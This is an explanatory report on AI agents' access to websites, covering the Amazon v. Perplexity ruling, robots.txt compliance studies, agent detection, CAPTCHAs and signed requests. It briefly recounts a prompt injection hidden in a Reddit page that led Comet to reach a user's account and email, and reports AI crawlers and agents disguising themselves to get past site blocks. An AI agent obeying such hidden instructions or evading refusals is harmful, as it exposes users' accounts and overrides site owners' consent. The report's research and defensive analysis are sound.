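The opinion includes no example of a customer who received the wrong goods or lost money because of Comet. Amazon may have had trouble finding any, since the missing label made Comet's users hard to identify.

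The risk could still be large despite the weak evidence in this case. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration in which the makers of the Brave browser asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page that contained hidden instructions. The attack gained access to the user's Perplexity account and email. Such instructions could also be hidden in a product photo on Amazon's own site, where a browser maker would find them difficult to filter out. Educated Guesswork argues that this risk probably doesn't explain the lawsuit, because ordinary browsers also have serious security flaws and card fraud is an easier way to steal from shoppers.

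With no likely violation and little proof of harm, the other considerations also favoured Perplexity. An injunction would burden a product that Perplexity had spent large sums on and, Smith wrote, would "impair consumer choice".

### What Amazon can still do

Smith interpreted two statutes, applied them to one product on a preliminary record, and wrote that he was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. He expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, including under tort law, which covers claims such as trespass. Rijo (2026) therefore went too far in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* by writing that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar".

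According to footnote 5 of the opinion, Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. It can also keep using technical measures to block the Assistant. The ruling does not require Amazon to give anyone access, unlike the injunction hiQ once held against LinkedIn.

If Amazon enforces its contract by closing customers' accounts, it penalizes people who can't change how Perplexity's Assistant identifies itself, rather than Perplexity, and loses a shopper with each closure. This is much less practical for Amazon than a single court order against Perplexity.

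In his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring a computer-crime claim against the customer if the customer is the one who accesses Amazon. Under *Power Ventures*, a letter to the customer might revoke their permission. Smith's concern about criminalising shoppers suggests that the Ninth Circuit would resist such a claim, but he did not rule it out. Goldman also fears that websites will respond with more restrictive contracts, which people could break without knowing it.

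### If the browser runs on the provider's servers

Suppose another company sells an agent that does the same job but runs the browser on the company's own servers. When the customer again asks for paper towels, those servers open Amazon's page, hold the login cookie and send every click.

Smith's first two steps still apply, because access means entry and the provider is a company. The third step no longer fits the facts, because the provider's computer now communicates directly with Amazon's. Amazon would therefore have a considerably better argument that the provider had entered.

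The provider could reply that the customer still gave the order. Goldman mentions *Cablevision*, where a court held that the customers of a remote video-recording service, not the company running it, made the copies because the customers pressed the button. That was a copyright case, but it shows that owning the machine doesn't always make a company the legal actor.

| Arrangement | Computer that contacts the shop | Source of the clicks | Developer's position on "access" |
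|---|---|---|---|
| Browser and model on the customer's computer | Customer's | Model on the customer's computer | Probably stronger than Perplexity's |
| Comet | Customer's | Model on Perplexity's servers | Amazon unlikely to prove access on this record |
| Browser on the provider's servers | Provider's | Model on the provider's servers | Undecided, but weaker than Perplexity's |
| Customer's browser used as a relay for the provider's own requests | Customer's | Provider, without a customer's request | Undecided, and probably weak |

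If a court found that the provider had accessed Amazon, it would have to decide whether the provider had permission. *Power Ventures* suggests that Amazon's letter would have ended that permission. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, a post that Reason published between the hearing and the ruling, law professor Orin Kerr (2026) prefers a test under which someone who uses another person's login has that person's rights when, and only when, acting as that person's agent. Kerr once gave his assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect his students' assignments, and he considers her access fully authorized. A man who bought a LendingTree password from a customer's employee and used it for his own profit had no such authority.

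Under that test, a provider could use a customer's session to buy the paper towels the customer wanted, but not to gather prices for its own database.

Kerr also questions whether a shop's login is the kind of gate that earlier cases dealt with. In *Power Ventures* the login protected private messages, but many shops use accounts mostly to track customers and show them advertising. EFF similarly argues that a product page anyone can open does not become private just because the visitor is logged in. That argument is stronger for browsing than for the checkout or a list of past orders, which a stranger can't see.

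The two designs could produce the same clicks and the same order but carry different legal risks for the provider. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the question is whether the law can treat an agent's actions as access by its developer, and a cautious developer now has a reason to keep the browser on the customer's computer. The ruling may therefore encourage companies to build agents that are harder for platforms to recognise.

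Goldman expects courts to look closely at what each provider does for its users and to hold it responsible once it does too much, though nobody has yet defined how much that is. He compares the dispute to *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG helped by relaying their requests through many internet addresses. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories, which suggests that Amazon might still win against Perplexity on other grounds. Goldman warns that deciding providers' responsibility case by case would bring inconsistent results and high legal costs.

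### Who should choose the software

The argument about access reflects a disagreement over whether customers or platforms should decide what software customers use. Amazon told the Ninth Circuit that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences", according to MLex (2026). Trade associations for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs. Their members run large websites and have similar reasons to want control over automated visitors.

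Perplexity argued that Amazon's motive was to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). A rule that lets a platform exclude any agent by sending a letter doesn't require a court to determine the platform's motive.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight Institute were more concerned about journalism and research. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that a tool acting with a user's consent "stands in the user's shoes". It gives the example of the Citizen Browser Project, which built a browser that let volunteers share what Facebook and YouTube showed them. If a letter from a platform could make using such a tool a hacking offence, the platform could stop an investigation into its own conduct by sending one. EFF adds that Facebook threatened the makers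 of an alternative browser in 2020, and that the same theory could apply to password managers and screen readers for blind people.

These examples show that a broad platform veto would also apply to useful software. But an agent acting with its user's consent isn't necessarily safe, because a platform can't tell from that consent whether the agent understands its instructions or can resist an attack.

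McCarthy proposes a compromise in which courts distinguish malicious automation from "disclosed, user-directed software". Comet's users directed it, but it did not identify itself to Amazon. If it had, Amazon would have blocked it. The compromise therefore works only if platforms must accept at least some agents that identify themselves, and Smith's ruling does not create that duty.

### Rehearing refused

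In June, the judges had been sceptical of Perplexity and had struggled with the arguments on both sides, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). Riley's *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026) reported that one judge also worried about the unintended consequences of upholding the ban.

On August 18, Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 of the court's judges. It argued that the panel should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and followed *Power Ventures*. It also feared that the ruling would "occupy the field" because so few other decisions deal with agents, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). The deference argument is debatable, since the companies largely agreed on how Comet works and disagreed mainly on how to classify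 it legally.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court turned Amazon down on September 10. That left the August ruling in place and the lawsuit unresolved. The panel had sent the case back to the trial court, where Amazon can try to prove that Perplexity controls the Assistant more closely than the first record showed. Amazon could still act against other agents without winning there, and it banned Meta's agent in the same month.

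## Measurements of what automated visitors do when told to stay out

Few website owners sue the operators of automated visitors. Most put a rule in robots.txt, some add a technical block, and the operator then decides how to respond. Since early 2025, several research groups have used server logs and purpose-built websites to measure what the visitors do.

These studies have mainly covered three kinds of software. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collect pages in bulk for training AI models. Search crawlers build the indexes that search engines and chatbots use. User-triggered fetchers, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, get a page when someone asks a chatbot about it. Like an agent, a fetcher acts on a user's request, but it only reads pages. The studies did not measure agents that log in, buy things or send messages.

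### Three rules on one university site

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues analysed 3.9 million requests to 36 of their university's websites between February 12 and March 29, 2025. On one busy site, they tried three increasingly strict robots.txt files for two weeks each. The first specified a 30-second delay between requests, the second allowed access to only one folder, and the third disallowed all access. The last two files exempted eight bots, most of them from search engines. For comparison, the researchers had recorded bots' behaviour under a permissive file in January.

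The researchers scored each bot on its compliance with each rule. Under the complete ban, the score was the share of a bot's requests that went to robots.txt itself, which any bot may read. Scores averaged 62% for the delay, 31% for the single folder and 26% for the ban, and the researchers concluded that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules.

The averages are a poor guide to the rules' effect, though. A bot that visits once an hour satisfies a 30-second delay without ever reading the file, and the researchers also counted a visitor that made only one request as compliant. By the study's significance tests, the delay improved compliance in six bots and the ban improved it in 12. The ban therefore seems to have had more effect than the delay, even though many bots ignored it.

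| Bot | 30-second delay | One folder only | Complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Headless Chrome (various operators) | 4% | 28% | 1% |

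Bots from known companies did not always comply. Apple promises that Applebot respects robots.txt, but it scored 4% under the ban. Scrapers often use Headless Chrome, a browser that runs without a screen, instead of a named bot. It scored 1%.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier and much smaller test of seven AI crawlers. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, six respected robots.txt, as their operators had promised, while Bytespider, whose operator had made no such promise, ignored it.

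A bot can also break a new rule because it hasn't read the file that contains it. During the complete ban, 15 of the 47 bots never requested the file. On three other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week. This may explain why ChatGPT-User obeyed the complete ban but behaved under the earlier single-folder rule much as it had in January.

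### Fetches made for a user

By late 2026, ChatGPT-User had apparently stopped reading robots.txt. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested fetchers between September 15 and November 10 by asking AI services about pages on two websites the researchers had built. They put a different tag in the web address they gave each service, to tell which service had caused a request even if the fetcher disguised itself.

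Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. ChatGPT-User never requested it, and the researchers could not link any request for the file to the fetcher of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Both sites allowed every bot, so no fetcher disobeyed a ban. But a fetcher that doesn't read the file cannot follow it unless its operator gets the rules some other way.

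The companies' stated policies mostly fit these results. Anthropic says its bots respect robots.txt and makes no exception for fetches that a user requests. OpenAI says "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each fetch. xAI's documentation doesn't cover this. OpenAI's product complied with robots.txt less than it had in early 2025, but it was no harder to identify, so a site could still block it by name.

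Such a refusal seems to work on the fetchers that identify themselves. When the test sites returned a "forbidden" error, OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers each made one request and stopped. xAI's fetcher made several overlapping requests whether or not the page was available. It used the user-agent strings of ordinary Mac browsers, and its 8,286 requests came from 7,774 internet addresses across about 1,260 networks. That is barely more than one request per address, so a rate limit on each address would have had almost no effect.

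A site can also lose control over how its content is used even if the chatbot's own fetcher never visits. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that showed each visiting scraper different details, such as a different home town for the same fictional person. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeatedly gave the details shown to one scraper, that scraper had probably supplied its information.

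Chatbots often repeated details that only search engines' crawlers had seen. Once a search engine had indexed a page, neither a robots.txt ban nor taking the site offline did much to keep the page's content out of chatbots' answers. A site owner who wants to prevent this may have to block the search engine too and lose the readers it sends.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, made the best-known accusation of deliberate evasion, against Perplexity. Some Cloudflare customers had blocked both of Perplexity's declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, but said that Perplexity could still get their content. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how the company investigated.

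Cloudflare registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed. It banned all bots in robots.txt and set firewall rules to block Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity described their contents in detail. According to Cloudflare, after the declared bot was blocked, another visitor arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac and switched between IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range.

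Cloudflare said it saw the same pattern across tens of thousands of domains. It estimated that the declared fetcher made 20 to 25 million requests a day and the undeclared one 3 to 6 million. If both estimates are right, between 11% and 23% of this traffic was disguised.

When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped. It also stopped when Cloudflare removed the ban from the file and showed it a block page instead, and no disguised visitor followed.

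Perplexity rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, called the post a "sales pitch", said the screenshots in it showed that no content had been accessed, and said the bot "isn't even ours", according to CyberScoop. Perplexity later said that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of an outside service it used, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. It also argued that Cloudflare could not tell malicious scraping from fetches requested by users, Montti wrote in Search Engine Journal.

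The claim that no content was accessed is hard to reconcile with detailed answers about sites that had never been indexed. The traffic estimate might include requests the outside service made for other customers, but the use of that service is a weaker defence against the test itself. If a contractor fetched the pages for Perplexity, Perplexity still got content from sites that had refused it.

Cloudflare sells bot blocking, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. In its post, it told customers that its products already stopped the undeclared crawler and that it had added a blocking rule for all customers, including those on its free plan. It also reported that the crawler failed its challenges and that Perplexity's answers became less specific when a block worked. Those results suggest that barriers restrained Perplexity more than robots.txt did, but they also favour Cloudflare's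 own products. Repeating the test now might not settle the matter, because Cloudflare expected the crawler's behaviour to change once the post was public.

### The argument that a user's request is different

The disagreement is partly about the word "crawler". The internet standard for robots.txt covers crawlers, which it describes as automated clients, but doesn't address fetches triggered by a user. In *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My*, Kozak (2024) discussed an earlier dispute over Perplexity and suggested clarifying the standard or writing separate rules for such fetches. Neither proposal had settled the question by late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were still applying robots.txt differently.

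Pattison and colleagues make a more careful version of Perplexity's comparison between its fetcher and a human assistant. They argue that a delegate only exercises a right the user already has, so if a person may read a page, banning their agent from reading it for them needs a good reason. They also want agents to identify themselves and their purpose, so they don't defend disguise.

This argument works less well if the agent's operator keeps what it reads, because a human assistant who kept a copy and read it to strangers would be doing more than exercising one customer's right. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used a page fetched for one customer to answer a question from another in every trial the researchers completed through the companies' APIs. OpenAI reused its copy for about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI could give outdated answers for a day or more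 after a page changed.

Sharing copies reduces the number of requests a site has to serve. But a publisher that charges per fetch is paid only once, however many people get an answer from the copy, and a publisher that withdraws a page cannot be sure when copies will stop circulating. The argument that an agent acts on its user's behalf is stronger for a browser agent that works in one customer's account and keeps no copies for other users.

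Most agent developers have not explained their position this fully. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found clear promises to respect robots.txt for only six of 30 agents. For 21, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI. One developer, Browser Use, advertised that its agent could bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

The Index documents what developers say about their agents but did not test how the agents behave. It draws on public documents up to the end of 2025. The companies were invited to correct it, but only four sent substantive comments. An agent with no published policy might still obey every robots.txt file it encounters, and Applebot's score shows that a published promise doesn't guarantee compliance.

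### The load on websites

Site owners care about compliance partly because automated visits cost money. Chen and colleagues cite figures from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, showing that bots accounted for roughly 35% of its page views but more than 65% of its most resource-intensive requests. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in regional caches, but bots often request rarely read pages, which have to come from its main data centres. If both percentages describe the same traffic, a bot's request was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be among the most resource-intensive.

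User-triggered fetchers may also tend to fetch obscure pages. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, analysed logs from Glasp, their own site of YouTube summaries, for the four weeks ending on November 23, 2026. Of the pages that ChatGPT-User fetched, 58% had received no verified visit from Google's or Bing's main crawler in the previous three to four weeks. Glasp is unusual in having a very large number of little-read pages, so the share could be much lower on other sites.

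Chen and colleagues report that fetches prompted by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold across Cloudflare's network during 2025. They also cite a study in which a single question could trigger 10 to 40 fetches.

An overloaded site can send a Retry-After header, which specifies how long a visitor should wait before trying again. Chen and colleagues sent one specifying ten seconds to fetchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and none of the three waited that long and then retried. Anthropic's stopped after one request. OpenAI's stopped when the error indicated too many requests, but retried before the ten seconds had passed when the error indicated that the site was unavailable. xAI's sent its usual batch of overlapping requests.

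### How many sites refuse

Sites began to refuse AI crawlers in large numbers in 2023. Longpre and colleagues examined the websites behind widely used collections of AI training text in 2024, and *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new system of consent and payment, summarises their results. In April 2023, almost none of that text came from sites whose robots.txt files restricted AI crawlers. A year later, more than 5% did, as did over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

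Liu and colleagues found that websites added rules for AI crawlers more slowly after an initial surge, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of startups' websites. A small but growing number of sites explicitly invited AI crawlers. Liu and colleagues probably undercounted refusals because they left out sites that had blocked the crawler collecting the robots.txt files.

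News publishers' sites are among the most restrictive. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) that 60.0% of reputable news sites banned at least one AI bot in robots.txt in May 2025, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A chatbot that obeys these files may therefore have easier access to unreliable news than to reliable news.

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) measured technical refusals instead of robots.txt rules, so its figures don't continue the same trend. Between 17.7% and 27.8% of sites denied requests that named an AI bot, depending on the bot. Only 5.7% denied requests that named an unknown research bot belonging to no company, so requests naming an AI bot were three to five times as likely to be denied.

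The researchers also sampled sites ranked between 10,000th and one millionth in popularity. About a fifth of these sites denied training crawlers, but only 7.8% to 10.9% denied the fetchers that act for users. Cloudflare served half of the sampled sites, and 25% of those denied GPTBot, a training crawler, while 9% denied ChatGPT-User, a user fetcher. The researchers attribute this gap to Cloudflare's default rule against training crawlers, which, if they are right, means that one company's default setting determines much of what AI bots can reach.

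These refusals give operators an incentive to disguise their bots. An operator that keeps its bot's real name may lose access to a quarter of the sites it wants, and replacing that name with Chrome's takes almost no effort.

### Visitors missing from the logs

Researchers can use server logs to score a visitor's compliance only if they can identify the visitor. In Kim and colleagues' data, known bots made 42% of visits. The rest came from people and from software the researchers could not identify, and the compliance scores exclude nearly all of that software.

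Suppose 1,000 agents encounter a ban. Of these, 600 give their real names, and 540 of those leave. The other 400 falsely identify themselves as the Chrome browser and stay. A researcher who counts only the agents that gave their real names will report 90% compliance, although only 54% of all the agents complied.

The error grows if the ban makes agents hide. An agent that stops identifying itself and returns posing as a Chrome browser is recorded as one bot that complied and one new human visitor. Cloudflare's customers described something like this. They saw that Perplexity's declared bots were being blocked, but still found their content in Perplexity's answers.

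Browser agents are especially easy to miss. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* gives the example of Perplexity's Comet, whose requests look like those of a person using Chrome at home. In a later report, TollBit describes companies that rent out cloud browsers for AI developers' agents to control, and says publishers cannot distinguish these visitors from people. TollBit sells publishers services for managing AI bots, so it has a reason to stress how many go undetected, but Comet's design is not in dispute.

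Anyone relying on logs can also blame a company for what an impostor did. Kim and colleagues found signs of impostors for 18 bots. When at least 90% of a bot's traffic came from one network, they treated its requests from any other network as suspicious. Only 33 of Googlebot's 9,103 visits looked suspicious, but the university filtered out many impostors before they reached the logs, so sites without such filters may see far more.

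On Glasp's site, Cloudflare could not verify a single request in the name of Perplexity-User, and 99% of them came from networks not listed for Perplexity. Watanabe and Nakayashiki could not tell whether Perplexity had sent them from somewhere unexpected or other people were using its name. If those visitors had ignored a ban, a study that relied on names would have blamed Perplexity, perhaps wrongly. (A cryptographic signature on each request would help with impostors, but not with agents that don't want to be known.)

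The tagged addresses, planted details and new domains in the other tests avoid much of this problem, because the researcher starts with the chatbot and traces the visit back to it. But these methods work only for products that a researcher can question, which excludes an agent that a stranger runs privately on a home computer. The closest substitute is the 1% score for headless Chrome, and even those visitors had left a label that identified them.

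## Tests of whether a platform can recognise an agent

Server logs can't show how many agents pass for people, so researchers have built their own websites, sent both agents and people to them, and checked which visitors a detector recognised as agents. In 2026, these detectors caught nearly every agent that ran with its default settings, but the tests included too few people to show how often the detectors would turn away real customers.

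### What an agent shares with its user

A website has four main kinds of evidence about a visitor. The network address shows whose network a request came from. Browser traits include the browser's version, screen size, fonts and number of processor cores, and how it sets up an encrypted connection. Timing and movement evidence comes from how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer. Account history includes past purchases and cookies from earlier visits.

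| Signal | Agent on a provider's servers | Agent in the user's own browser |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | A data centre, or a relay through a home connection | The user's |
| Browser traits | Often the same unusual set-up on every visit | Mostly the user's |
| Timing and movement | The agent's | The agent's |
| Account history | The user's, after login | The user's |

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents and found that an agent in the user's own browser differs from the user mainly in how it types, scrolls and clicks. Claude's Chrome extension, for example, reported the traits of the browser it was installed in and could use that browser's cookies. ChatGPT Agent, which runs on OpenAI's servers, always reported the same screen size and 13 processor cores.

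A platform might also use account history to notice when a customer's usual shopping pattern changes, even if every other signal matches. None of the experiments below tested this, because their agents did not work in accounts with years of purchases.

### Three experiments

Fayolle and colleagues built nine websites, each with a different defence or combination of defences, and asked the agents to fill in a form on each. The defences included robots.txt, two kinds of CAPTCHA and several free Cloudflare products. OpenClaw got through all nine, and so did Claude's extension when it used Sonnet 4.5. With Opus 4.5, the extension failed one of the CAPTCHAs. Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to a CAPTCHA, stopped ChatGPT Agent by leaving it on a verification page that never finished loading.

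The researchers then trained their own classifier to identify which tool or browser had made each visit. Using network addresses alone, it was right 60% of the time. Browser traits raised this to 93%, and all the technical signals together to 99.3%. But the human visits all came from the researchers' own two Linux computers, so the classifier only had to distinguish agents from those two machines. This is much easier than distinguishing them from the millions of different computers that a shop's customers use.

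*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents, including Comet, ChatGPT Agent and Claude's extension, with 56 students using their own computers. The agents and students all booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. Each agent completed about 1,000 sessions, and the students completed 546 in total.

The researchers scored their detector with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many members of each group a detector finds with how often its labels are right. The detector scored 0.82 with browser traits alone and 0.999 with behaviour alone, and it made no mistakes with both. The students typed more slowly and less evenly than any agent, and only the students moved the pointer continuously. The detector needed about a minute of activity to perform at its best, so a shop could reasonably wait until checkout to decide.

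The detector performed worse on tasks it had not been trained on. The worst case was flight booking, where the score from behaviour alone dropped to 0.63, though adding browser traits raised it to 0.97. These scores also count mistaking one agent for another as an error, so 0.63 does not mean that a third of the agents passed as people. The drop suggests that a detector trained on one site may need retraining before it works on another.

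The third experiment shows that a detector with only two labels can mistake agents for humans. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to sort visitors into humans and bots, then showed them 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser. Three of the four labelled between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human. After the researchers added "agent" as a third label, their detectors caught every agent session.

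That perfect score comes from a single agent set-up. The human data came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, while Claude filled in forms, searched and read articles. The detectors may therefore have learned some differences between the tasks as well as between people and software.

Wang and colleagues also tested what a small website owner could actually switch on. With Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots enabled, only one of the seven agents, Manus, failed to complete its tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, and the researchers think it was caught because it identifies itself. (Cloudflare did block some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but not the browsers running on the researchers' own machines.)

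The laboratory detectors did better, but they were tested on undisguised agents. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues' detector never classified an agent with default input settings as a person, but often did once the agent was disguised.

### Human-verification puzzles

If a site can't tell whether a visitor is a person, it can ask them to solve a puzzle. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) reported in May 2025 that the best agents still trailed people by 53.3% on 20 puzzle types. A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on ten types. The table gives the success rates of the four best.

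| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Solving process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 49% | 9% | 11% |

The last two columns cover only some of the puzzle types, but that explains little of the drop. On the eight types where the researchers also checked how the model reached its answer, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88% without the check and 24% with it. All four models could copy out distorted text almost perfectly, so the oldest kind of CAPTCHA now offers little protection.

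Even the lower scores would let many agents through. If a site allows three attempts and each has an independent 45% chance of success, an agent gets in 83% of the time. Models released since these tests probably do better. A site can respond with harder puzzles or more of them, but Fayolle and colleagues warn that adding more CAPTCHAs makes a site much less pleasant for people.

### How many blocked visitors are people?

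A detector can classify almost every visitor correctly and still block many customers, because people usually outnumber agents. Suppose a shop receives a million visits, 2% of them from agents. If its detector catches 95% of agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of human visits, it will flag 9,800 human visits.

- There are 20,000 agent visits, and the detector flags 19,000 of them.
- There are 980,000 human visits, and the detector flags 9,800 of them.
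- If the shop blocks everyone flagged, it blocks 28,800 visits, and 34% of those are from people.

In general, if a is the share of visits made by agents, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of blocked visits that come from people is

f(1 − a) / [f(1 − a) + h·a]

| Case | Agents' share of visits | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | People among those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 95% | 1% | 34% |
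| Fewer agents | 0.5% | 95% | 1% | 68% |
| More agents | 10% | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| Perfect hit rate | 2% | 100% | 1% | 33% |
| Fewer false alarms | 2% | 95% | 0.1% | 5% |

Reducing false alarms would greatly lower the share of blocked visits that come from people, while catching the last few agents would barely change it. However, these experiments measured the false-alarm rate least well. Wang and colleagues tested on a fifth of their data, which included about 109 human sessions. Finding no errors in 109 sessions is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 2.7%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 58% of the visits blocked in the starting case would be from people. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, researchers would need about 1,500 human sessions without a mistake, preferably each from a different person.

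The share of agents is also uncertain. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) attributes 57.4% of web requests to machines, but that figure includes search crawlers and every other kind of bot. Agents could make up a far smaller share of logged-in shoppers.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends limiting consequential actions whoever performs them, for instance with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer or a way to undo the order. A shop with such limits doesn't have to block everyone it suspects of being an agent, so a customer it wrongly suspects loses a few seconds instead of a purchase. The limits also apply to agents that the shop never notices.

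### How a signed request works

If an agent identifies itself, the platform doesn't have to guess. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the leading proposal for this, Web Bot Auth. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. In September 2026 the proposal was still a draft in a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

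Cryptographic signing relies on a pair of keys. The agent's operator signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but can't forge new ones.

1. The operator publishes its public key at a fixed address on its own website and keeps the private key secret.
2. For each request, the agent signs the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the public key, and the times at which the signature was made and will expire.
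3. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site applies its own rule for that operator. It might admit the agent, limit its rate or refuse it.

Signatures prevent impersonation, because only someone with OpenAI's private key can produce OpenAI's signature. They also work when an agent changes its network address, and without a prior agreement between the site and the operator.

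Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. By default, the signature also doesn't cover the contents of the request, such as the items in an order. It doesn't identify a single agent, because people can copy a key any number of times (*AI Identity*, 2026), and an ordinary script can use the key too (*Proof-of-Agentness*, 2026). Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that knowing who is requesting access doesn't settle whether to grant it.

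A blocked operator can set up a new address with a new key. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they wrote the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. Sites can limit the damage by giving unfamiliar operators a small allowance. But they can't treat a missing signature as a warning sign, because most requests, including nearly all those from people, are unsigned.

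### Naming the user and the permission

Suppose 10,000 customers use the same shopping agent and one of them pays with stolen cards. If the shop can identify only the agent's operator, it has to refuse all 10,000 or none. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this problem of a site seeing the intermediary but not the person behind it. One answer, described in Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), is a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent.

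In other proposals, requests also show what the user has allowed the agent to do. In *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), each request identifies the agent and the user it represents, though the user may stay anonymous. It also includes a delegation token, which links the agent to the user's existing login with a service. Loosemore describes the checks a service could then make. If a customer let an agent spend up to $120 on running shoes before Friday, the shop would first check the operator's signature, then whether the permission covers this exact purchase, and finally its own limits. If an attacker hijacked the agent and told it to buy gift cards, the purchase would fail the second check.

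| Approach | Identifies the operator | Distinguishes users | Shows what the user allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Only if honest | No | No |
| Web Bot Auth | Yes, by the address of its key | No | No |
| Web Bot Auth with a user ID | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delegation token | Yes, if the request is also signed | Yes, unless anonymous | Yes |

A delegation token offers the most protection but needs the most cooperation, because it is useful only if the site agrees to honour it. A shop that doesn't want outside agents has little reason to do so. By contrast, a site can check a Web Bot Auth signature without having dealt with the operator before.

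### Adoption in late 2026

Few agents signed their requests in late 2026. ChatGPT Agent already did when Fayolle and colleagues tested it early in the year. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports findings by the security company DataDome that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse assistant around October 12, without announcing it. Few of Muse's requests were signed by the end of that month. Wang and colleagues list OpenAI's Atlas browser, Browser Use, Skyvern and Comet as agents that did not take part in signing. Comet's missing label was at issue in Amazon's lawsuit.

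Companies such as Cloudflare and DataDome can check signatures for websites, which makes the system easier to adopt. Cloudflare alone served 22.7% of websites in May 2026, according to a figure that Fayolle and colleagues cite. In June, *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) reported that browser makers were working with Cloudflare on a protocol to verify legitimate visits by both people and agents.

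### Why an agent might hide

Platforms can easily refuse an agent that identifies itself. Manus was the only agent that Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked, apparently because it had identified itself. ChatGPT Agent signed its requests and could not get past Turnstile, while OpenClaw and Claude's extension could. Fayolle and colleagues suspect that something in ChatGPT Agent's request headers held it up, but they do not blame the signature. A signature would also make Amazon's ban on Muse easier to enforce.

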